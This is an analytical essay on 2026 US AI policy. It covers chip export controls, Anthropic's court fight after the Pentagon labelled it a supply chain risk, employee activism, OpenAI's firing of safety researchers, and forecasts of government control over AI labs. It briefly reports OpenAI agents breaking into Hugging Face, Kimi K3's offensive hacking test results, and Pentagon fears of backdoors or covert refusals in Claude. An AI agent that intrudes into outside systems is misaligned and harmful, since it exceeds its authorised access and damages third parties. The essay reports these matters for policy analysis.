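The best evidence in favour is that Chinese models still trail the leading American ones. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results of hacking tests that British and American government testers ran on Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. One test used 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, while the best closed models managed it on about 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5.

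These results show a gap in one field, and Kimi K3's overall score rests on a single benchmark. They also don't show what caused the gap, because American laboratories have more money as well as more chips. Nobody knows how good Kimi K3 would have been if Moonshot could have bought whatever it wanted. Kimi K3 completed the simulated break-in once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models, so the controls have not stopped a Chinese firm from building a model with this ability.

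The evidence that companies evade the controls is stronger than the evidence of how much they do so. BIS's decision to add five countries to its licensing rules suggests that chips had gone missing there. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats want records of an investigation into suspected diversion of Nvidia's chips through Singapore. Companies could also rent chips abroad without smuggling any. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that the earlier rules covered sales to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, but the new one had to add a control on the data centres that served them.

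American companies have lost sales, though the licence data can't show how many. About 2.5 million of the chips that companies asked to sell were not approved, but some of these requests were probably speculative or duplicates rather than firm orders. The approved total is also a poor guide to actual sales, because Nvidia later decided to stop shipping H200s.

Strict controls also have a longer-term drawback. *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that they encourage buyers to switch to foreign suppliers and other countries to develop alternatives, as happened with satellites and encryption. The same argument supports selling some chips to China, since a Chinese laboratory that can buy Nvidia's chips has less reason to help a Chinese chipmaker improve. But the 879,000 approved chips would fill almost nine clusters of 100,000, each large enough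 to train a frontier model. If the controls are meant to keep computing power scarce in China, exceptions on that scale would largely defeat their purpose.

### Did firms and scientists resist?

Firms resisted less uniformly than Leung expected. Chipmakers resisted, as she predicted, by lobbying against the rules and redesigning their products to get around them. American AI laboratories had less reason to resist, because chip controls held back their Chinese competitors and did the laboratories almost no harm. Anthropic has publicly argued for stricter controls on chip sales to China.

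Anthropic objected when a control applied to its own product, but it complied within hours, and others filed the lawsuit. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided it uses a fair and transparent process set out in law. Its complaint was about how officials used their power, and was much milder than the encryption companies' complaints in the 1990s.

Scientists' resistance is harder to judge. Security experts signed an open letter against the Fable order. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes their complaint that the order took the best models away from people who defend computer networks. Leung had in mind a broader revolt by an international research community, and neither the chip rules nor the June order caused one. Foreign governments may have been more alarmed. The French president warned that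 Europeans could not build on models that Washington might switch off overnight.

### What the states require

The general laws that bind AI developers inside the US come mainly from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident.

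Neither law requires a company to get permission before releasing a model, so both rank well below licensing on the control ladder. They constrain companies mostly by making it harder to hide problems. The June letter to Anthropic was a far stronger constraint, but it depended on officials deciding to act, while the duties in the state laws apply all the time.

Some Republicans have tried to override the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so companies must still comply unless a court or Congress intervenes.

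## Have AI firms split over working with the military?

Leung's second prediction was that AI firms would split over whether to sell to the state for defence. She expected the willing firms to be mostly ones the public rarely notices, such as traditional defence contractors, and a few famous companies to refuse on ethical grounds. AI companies did split over military work in 2026, but they disagreed about the terms, and the main companies involved were all famous and had all signed contracts with the Pentagon.

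### Project Maven

In April 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to bring machine learning into military work, starting with software to analyse drone footage. The press revealed in March 2018 that Google was one of the contractors. More than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the work, and in June the company said it would not renew the contract. It then published principles that ruled out AI weapons. In October it withdrew from bidding for a large military cloud contract, citing those principles and its lack of some required certifications.

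Leung disagreed with those who expected AI companies to go on refusing military work, and pointed to companies that were already doing it. BAE Systems, Booz Allen Hamilton and Raytheon had recently won contracts involving AI, and Booz Allen's was worth $886 million. Anduril, a young defence company, had started work on Project Maven, plausibly in Google's place.

Firms like these were already selling AI to the military in 2019, so her claim that some firms would be willing was true when she made it. Her claim about which firms would be willing is easier to test, and her own evidence for it was mixed. Amazon and Microsoft are among the best-known companies and both faced protests, but Amazon went on selling facial recognition to the government in 2018, and Microsoft kept its military cloud business.

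### The famous companies change their rules

Between 2024 and early 2025, four leading AI developers relaxed their rules on military and intelligence work.

| Company | Earlier rule | Change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No "military and warfare" uses | Dropped in January 2024, though a ban on developing weapons stayed |
| Anthropic | The same usage policy for governments as for other customers | Exceptions from June 2024 for selected agencies, for example to analyse foreign intelligence |
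| Meta | No military use of its Llama models | Exception from November 2024 for US agencies and their contractors |
| Google | No AI for weapons, under its 2018 principles | Dropped in February 2025 |

By July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Google, which had left Project Maven, was working for the Pentagon again.

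The contractors often became partners of the famous companies rather than the substitutes Leung had imagined. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it would work with Anduril on defences against drones, and much of the military's use of Anthropic's Claude models came through other companies' platforms.

Anthropic was one of the more committed suppliers. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The Pentagon also gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, lists these among the undisputed facts of the quarrel that followed.

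### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

Anthropic's rules for the military were looser than its rules for ordinary customers. By January 2026 the military rules permitted offensive cyber operations, for instance. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control.

In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses", according to Anthropic's later court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so an exception for Anthropic would have broken a general policy.

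Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet be trusted to control weapons, given the harm a mistake might do. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A government may lawfully obtain many separate pieces of information about a person, and AI makes it easy to assemble them for everybody. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The exceptions he sought concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes him. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

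The Pentagon mainly argued that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool, and that a supplier should not have a veto. It also said it wanted to do neither of the things Anthropic feared. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

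Both sides had reasons to fight over the clauses even if neither wanted these uses. The government's lawyers usually decide first what counts as lawful, and the law can change, so a promise to obey it gave Anthropic less assurance than a contractual ban would. The Pentagon worried that even a clause it never meant to break would give a company grounds to question an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call them in real time for an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, though Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

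At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5pm on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's contractors and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

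### What could the Defense Production Act have compelled?

Hegseth never used the Act, so no court has decided how far it reaches. The Commerce Department's regulations allow some exceptions to the Title I power to put government orders first. A supplier that treats its customers alike can reject an order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if the order is for something it doesn't supply.

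The government would have had its strongest case if it had demanded more of what Anthropic already sold, for example by requiring the company to supply Claude Gov before serving commercial customers. This would not have resolved the dispute, because Anthropic was willing to supply Claude Gov.

An order to supply the same model without the two prohibitions would have been harder to defend. Anthropic could have argued that the prohibitions were part of its established terms. The government could have replied that limits on use are not terms of sale in the ordinary sense, and that Anthropic had waived so many other limits for the military that these two were hardly fixed. Either side might have won. If the government had won, Anthropic could have complied without any engineering work, because the prohibitions in the military usage policy existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see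 how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the prohibitions.

However, Claude's training can also make it refuse requests, and deleting a clause would not change that. To get a model that never refused a lawful military request, the government might have had to order Anthropic to train a new one, which looks much more like demanding a product the company doesn't supply. Anthropic would probably also have argued that the First Amendment protects its choices about how Claude behaves, but that claim is untested.

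Hegseth had weakened his case by telling Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, which made it harder to present Claude as indispensable. The penalties are also modest for a company of Anthropic's size. Wilfully disobeying the Act carries a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison, though the prison term might deter executives. The government can also ask a court to order compliance. An order for specialised chips, as Fischer and colleagues suggested, would be simpler because chips are goods that a buyer can use without the manufacturer's continued cooperation.

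### The blacklisting, and OpenAI's deal

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts, such as accounting.

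The formal designation, dated March 3, was narrower and covered procurement for national security systems. In a four-page memo justifying it, Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors, and that the company was increasingly hostile in the press.

The government's other actions fit poorly with a fear of sabotage. A few days before the designation, Hegseth was considering whether to compel Anthropic to supply the same model. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The military also kept using Claude during the Iran war, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon could reply that it needed time to replace a system it already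 depended on, but that explains the phase-out better than it explains the email.

Anthropic's rivals did not join it in refusing. Earlier that week, xAI had reportedly agreed to let the military use its Grok model in classified systems for any lawful purpose. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards OpenAI and the Pentagon had described were "safety theater".

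OpenAI said its agreement had limits too. The published wording barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. This is weaker than Anthropic's prohibition because the Pentagon sets that policy itself. OpenAI tightened the language on domestic surveillance a few days later, after heavy criticism.

By July, OpenAI was describing its limits in stronger terms. *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) quotes a statement that the company's contracts did not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems or high-stakes automated decisions. As described, these are Anthropic's two prohibitions plus a third. A company's summary of a contract can leave out important qualifications, so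 OpenAI may have conceded more than this suggests. But if the summary is accurate, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI roughly what it had punished Anthropic for demanding. Its real objection would then have been to Anthropic's conduct, or to the possibility that Anthropic would enforce the terms.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so on March 9 Anthropic sued in two courts. They reached opposite results.

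| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | August 27, for Anthropic | September 25, for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Main reason | The government was punishing criticism, with no evidence of likely sabotage | Anthropic builds limits into Claude, whatever its motives |
| Effect | Struck down this designation and found the wider bans unlawful | The Pentagon may remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work |

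In San Francisco, Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a proper hearing. Anthropic had given uncontradicted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. A deployed model doesn't change by itself, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic, which Lin thought rested mainly on the company's public criticism. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers.

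Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, which is close to the Trump administration, and filed a brief for the Pentagon in the Washington case. His point is a strong argument for buying from another supplier, but a much weaker one for the wider ban, which would have stopped contractors from dealing with Anthropic even on civilian work.

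The Washington appeals court had been more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box".

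In his majority opinion in September, Katsas reasoned that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design the model to refuse tasks the Pentagon thought the contract allowed. The court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but the legal question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had "no quarrel" with the San Francisco ruling, which concerned a different law.

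The fear has some basis, because the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude as the technology improved, and Anthropic could train each one to refuse more requests. In 2025 a commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But testing a new version before deployment should catch many such refusals, and the Pentagon could keep using the old version in the meantime.

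Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a reprinted news report. Her reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "supply chain risk", because a saboteur hides what they are doing, while Anthropic put its restrictions in the contract and argued about them for months.

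On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing, by the same panel or by the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance. Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). By early December the court had not announced a decision.

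Meanwhile, the Pentagon was replacing Claude. In September its officials expected to have moved all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On November 20 Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk, because its terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development. That complaint is broader than the one in the court record, where only two restrictions remained in dispute. In the spring, though, officials from several other agencies had discussed using Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software vulnerabilities, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it.

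### Did firms divide as Leung predicted?

Leung was right in 2019 that AI companies would not unite against military work. This was a useful correction so soon after Google withdrew from Project Maven.

She was mostly wrong about which companies would be willing. OpenAI, Google and xAI, among the most visible AI companies in the world, all chose to supply the Pentagon. She correctly expected the obscure firms and traditional contractors to be willing, but they already had been.

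It is also hard to find a leading American laboratory on the unwilling side. Anthropic supplied the military for about two years, agreed to drop most of its restrictions, and went to court partly to remain a supplier. It refused two uses, which OpenAI also refuses if its account of its own contracts is accurate. The companies differed over how firmly to insist on limits that the Pentagon didn't control, and Leung's two categories don't cover that kind of disagreement.

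The industry was less divided over the blacklisting than over the contracts. Four trade associations, including TechNet and the Information Technology Industry Council, filed a brief in Washington supporting Anthropic, as did some employees of OpenAI and Google in a personal capacity. The docket lists no brief from a rival laboratory in its own name. The associations' members had an interest in the outcome, since many also attach terms to the products they sell to the government.

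Leung's reasoning about public opinion holds up better than her forecast. She thought visible companies would have more to fear from a backlash, and OpenAI did face one. Claude topped Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend, and OpenAI soon revised its agreement. Public pressure seems to have affected the terms of OpenAI's military work without ending it.

She also assumed that firms could choose whether to cooperate. When Google left Project Maven, the Pentagon found other suppliers and took no action against Google. In 2026 the Pentagon tried to make refusal expensive. Anthropic told the court that the designation could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, far more than its $200 million contract was worth, because it also affected Anthropic's business with other contractors. Anthropic could still afford to refuse, since most of its money came from elsewhere, and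 investors valued it at almost $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November. An aerospace company that depended on military orders would have found it much harder to refuse.

If the Washington ruling stands, the Pentagon could treat any supplier that builds restrictions into its models, including OpenAI, as a supply chain risk. Companies would then have to trust the Pentagon not to use that power, give up their restrictions or leave the military market. That could eventually produce something like the division Leung predicted, although the government would have excluded some of the firms outside the market.

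## Have AI researchers lost influence?

Leung's third prediction was that AI researchers would become less influential, for two reasons. Firms would fund more of the research and do more of the innovation, making it harder for researchers to act independently of them. The government would also restrict researchers' movements and what they could share, through visa rules, deemed-export controls or prepublication reviews like the NSA's scheme for cryptography papers.

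When she wrote in 2019, many people expected the opposite. Google's staff had just pushed the company out of Project Maven. Project Dragonfly, the company's plan for a censored search engine in China, had also stalled after protests from employees, Amnesty International and the US government. Google's privacy team had discovered that Dragonfly was storing people's searches on a Chinese website, and managers then moved engineers off the project.

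Leung thought these two victories might be anomalies, because Amazon and Microsoft had not given in to other employee protests in 2018. Amazon employees had asked the company to stop supplying facial recognition software for use by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Microsoft employees had asked their company to end its work for ICE and withdraw its bid for a military cloud contract.

### Who depends on whom?

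Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, took researchers' power more seriously. Belfield, who worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, counted company staff, academics, students and campaigners as one community. He thought its activism had done well because its members shared a culture and companies could not find enough of them.

The second reason contradicts Leung's expectation that researchers would depend on whoever paid them. Belfield pointed out that an AI company also depends on its specialists, who are hard to replace and can easily find similar work elsewhere. He cited a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers overall. Both writers could be right about different people, since a famous scientist has far more bargaining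 power than a new graduate.

Belfield was less confident about the future. He thought universities might train enough new specialists to end the shortage, and that a larger community might agree on less. He also noted that non-disclosure agreements and the lack of unions favoured employers.

To judge whether AI researchers have lost influence, we need to distinguish three kinds: stopping a particular contract, changing a company's general policy, and changing what governments do. The table shows what researchers had achieved of each kind by 2019.

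| Kind of influence | What researchers achieved | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a contract or project | Google left Project Maven and largely gave up on Dragonfly | Amazon and Microsoft kept their government work |
| Changing company policy | Google's 2018 principles ruled out AI weapons | Google dropped that rule in February 2025 |
| Changing public policy | They helped to get autonomous weapons onto the United Nations' agenda | No international ban followed |

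### Contracts and company policy

Leung's forecast has been most accurate about military contracts. Google resumed working for the Pentagon, and OpenAI reworded its Pentagon agreement in response to criticism but did not end it. The OpenAI and Google employees who supported Anthropic in court did not stop their own companies from supplying the military.

Researchers may still affect the terms of such deals. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that they complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach an agreement with the Pentagon. This is weak evidence of researchers' influence, because Anthropic's chief executive was publicly refusing the same two uses of Claude.

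The evidence on company policy counts much more strongly against Leung's view. Curi reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, scrapped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also say they helped persuade OpenAI to work with state legislators instead of resisting regulation. The company later backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an auditing bill in California.

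Pay helps explain this. Competition for the most sought-after researchers pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and an OpenAI investor told Curi that AI companies must take safety seriously and accept regulation to keep such people. Private money seems to have made a small elite of researchers less dependent, because several rich companies wanted to hire them. Leung had expected it to make researchers more dependent.

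But the employees' account may exaggerate their importance. OpenAI told Curi that it ultimately based its positions on what it was seeing in its own technology, and people close to the companies said executives were also responding to a wider political backlash. Executives who expect regulation anyway have good reason to help write it, even if their staff don't press them to.

Researchers can also object only to what they know about. The podcaster Rob Wiblin complains that Anthropic privately promoted a draft federal bill that would have made it very hard for the government to halt dangerous AI training, in a way that left insiders little chance to object (*Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*). After heavy criticism online, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrode state laws. By Wiblin's account, its proposed changes still would not let states halt the training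 or use of a model. He wants staff to put more pressure on AI companies, so he is not a neutral source, but the episode suggests that staff may win concessions without getting their main demand.

### The OpenAI dismissals

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had argued for keeping AI models' reasoning visible to the people who monitor them, and two had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face that July.

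OpenAI dismissed researchers it suspected of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. Its security staff had asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to disappear, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times. The company said it dismissed them for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns.

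Korbak, Wang and Balesni dispute this. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking and say that working closely with outsiders was part of their jobs. Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI has not published the evidence that would settle the matter.

The dismissals could discourage other employees even if OpenAI's account is correct. Korbak and colleagues say that staff no longer know what they can safely do, because conduct that was normal in September apparently became grounds for dismissal in October. Wang warned remaining staff that they "could be next", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

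The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI had earlier fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations in the three researchers' letter, which included keeping its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company. In *AI #197*, thezvi reports that by December OpenAI had announced at least some arrangement of this kind. The researchers may have lost their jobs while their employer adopted part of what they wanted. But Sam Altman had already made that promise in September, so the arrangement can't be credited to the letter.

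### Who restricts publication and movement?

Leung expected the law to limit what AI researchers could publish. In the autumn of 2026 the clearest limits came from the companies, which wanted to protect commercial secrets as well as prevent misuse. Anthropic gave staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, much the same access as its own employees, but told employees not to share its model designs with the METR staff. After a similar trial at OpenAI, METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could publish, Hindustan Times reports.

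These arrangements complicate the forecast, because Leung defined researchers as people at universities and non-profit organisations. METR's staff fit that definition much better than OpenAI's do, and they gained access to the leading laboratories in 2026, but they needed those laboratories' permission to see the models and report what they found. This is close to the loss of independence Leung described, although it involves control of information more than research money.

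The strongest recent example of a security restriction on AI researchers themselves is the Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic. Under the order, a researcher's nationality could determine whether they were allowed to use the model they had helped to build. Leung had this kind of restriction in mind when she mentioned deemed exports. But the order lasted only a short time and applied to one company, so it does not show a lasting change in researchers' freedom.

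### "Pacing the Frontier"

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the best-known attempt by AI company employees to influence public policy, was launched on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It had 1,134 signatures at launch (Stan, 2026) and soon had more than 1,200. The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that AI could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical tools and rules that countries would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

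The signatories asked only for the means to slow AI development if that became necessary, which let people with quite different views sign. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. News reports often described the request as a call to slow down, as Gold (2026) did in the headline *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

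The signatories of the open letter were a small minority of their companies' staff, according to a rough count from the evening it launched. The count, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, took employee numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatories | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
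| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares understate support among researchers because the totals include people in other jobs. Senior scientists were especially well represented. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, as did Anthropic's chief science officer and its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

### What had the petition changed by December?

The companies moved further than the government did. On September 12 Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Other leading developers supported it, but White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, found policymakers divided. OpenAI later published a measurement of how well its basic models predict text, and suggested that such a measure could help people track and pace progress. This is at least a small example of the technical tools the signatories had asked for.

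On November 30 Amodei said Anthropic would delay the first stage of training for a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he also asked Congress to let the government temporarily halt dangerous development, and to stop developers from using their latest models to train new ones for 60 to 90 days.

It is hard to say how much of this the petition caused. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, by the lawyers Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), dates the new phase of the debate from Amodei's essay rather than the employees' petition. The Hugging Face attack had also given companies a reason to reconsider, whether or not their staff asked them to.

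The petition's request made little headway with the Trump administration. After the November elections, Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* described President Trump as firmly against pacing or any binding regulation. On December 3 officials met the companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the deadlines they agreed on concerned auditors, board committees and internal controls, and none limited the pace of development.

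Congress may be more sympathetic. Wiblin thinks it might have enough votes to override a veto on narrower measures such as whistleblower protections, though he isn't sure. Whistleblower protections would make dismissal a less effective threat, and so help researchers more directly than a statement about pacing.

### Does it count if the boss signs too?

Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the petition. Signing a petition alongside one's chief executive takes little courage, and it doesn't show who persuaded whom. Anthropic noted that its research, published a month earlier, had already pointed to the need for such tools, so the signatures probably didn't change the company's mind.

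The request also suited employers. A company that slows down alone may lose its lead, but it loses much less if its rivals must slow down too. The signatories made this argument themselves, and it gives a company a commercial reason to agree with its safety researchers. A petition for something expensive that employers opposed would have tested the signatories' power better.

There is some evidence, however, that ideas moved from researchers to executives. Korbak and colleagues say that Wang coined the term "pacing" while working at OpenAI, and that 394 OpenAI employees eventually signed. Altman and Amodei were both using the word by September. Researchers seem to have influenced how executives talked about the problem, even if executives still decided what to do about it. This influence gave Wang little protection, as she was dismissed three weeks after Altman's promise.

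Leung looks right about contracts and wrong, so far, about company policy. It is too early to say whether Leung is right about public policy. Researchers have attracted attention, but by December 2026 the federal government had not adopted their main request.

### Will automation weaken researchers?

If AI systems can do research, companies may need fewer researchers. Belfield did not discuss this kind of automation, but he thought workers would lose bargaining power if AI companies came to need less-skilled staff, because anyone who left would be easier to replace.

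If 100 of a laboratory's 1,000 equally productive researchers resigned in protest, it would lose a tenth of its research. If AI systems already did half of the work without supervision, it would lose only a twentieth. But if those systems needed people to direct them and doubled each person's output, the laboratory would still lose a tenth of its research, and that tenth would be twice as much work. Automation could therefore increase researchers' influence for a while and reduce it later, once the systems needed less direction.

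Even then, researchers would keep the power to draw attention to what happens inside their laboratories. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, his warnings about AI drew lawmakers' attention, KJZZ reports, and several colleagues who stayed at the company endorsed his concerns. People listened because he knew what was happening inside a leading laboratory, and that knowledge would matter even if the laboratory could replace his work the next day. But a company that needs few researchers also has few potential witnesses and can choose them more carefully, so Leung's forecast could come true for a reason she didn't give.

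## Is the US government taking control of the AI laboratories?

By early December 2026 the US government had announced no stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or any other leading AI laboratory. But it had tried to cut Anthropic off from federal business, used an export order to make the company withdraw two models, and discussed taking shares in several laboratories. Leung's predictions can't show whether these were steps towards a takeover because they don't cover ownership, but forecasts by other people do.

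### Three forecasts

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays, about two months after OpenAI fired him. He predicted some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028, and his main precedent was the Manhattan Project. Physicists knew in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible, but the US government did little for two years and then moved very fast. Aschenbrenner expected it to respond to AI in the same way. He thought that superhuman AI would determine who had military superiority, that a start-up could not protect the technology from Chinese spies, and that no government would leave such a weapon under the command of a company's board.

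Aschenbrenner mainly predicted that the government would direct the laboratories' work. He didn't necessarily expect it to seize anyone's shares. He thought the laboratories might join a government project more or less voluntarily, through defence contracts or a joint venture. The Manhattan Project also relied on private contractors.

The forecast of soft nationalisation, also from 2024, is based on a difference between AI and the bomb. When the government took over nuclear technology, there was hardly any private nuclear industry. Frontier AI already had more than $1 trillion of private funding, and much of the work happened inside companies such as Google that no government could easily buy. American officials had also favoured private enterprise since the 1980s. On this view, they would use many smaller powers, adding more as their security worries grew, and would nationalise a laboratory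 only as a last resort. Precedents include the nuclear regulator's permanent inspectors at power plants and the government's appointment of new chief executives at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008.

A later version of this forecast, in the Cairo Review, has three stages. The government first demands to see what laboratories are doing, then requires its permission for some training and releases, and finally draws laboratories into classified work and directs some of their capacity. Outright nationalisation becomes a serious option only if all this fails or there is a crisis.

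In *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, expected power to shift from governments to technology companies. They argued that these companies were gaining the kind of authority over their own domains that only states used to have. They used history mostly to show how AI differs from earlier technologies. Governments built the first nuclear weapons and could restrict the materials, whereas companies build AI, and software is easy to copy. They concluded that companies would need a place in international negotiations alongside governments.

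More than one of these forecasts could come true. A company might rival a state in 2026 and be working under government orders in 2028.

### How far up the ladder?

| Rung | Status | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | Done | The Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four laboratories, then turned against Anthropic |
| Funding | Absent on any large scale | Private investors and customers paid for frontier models |
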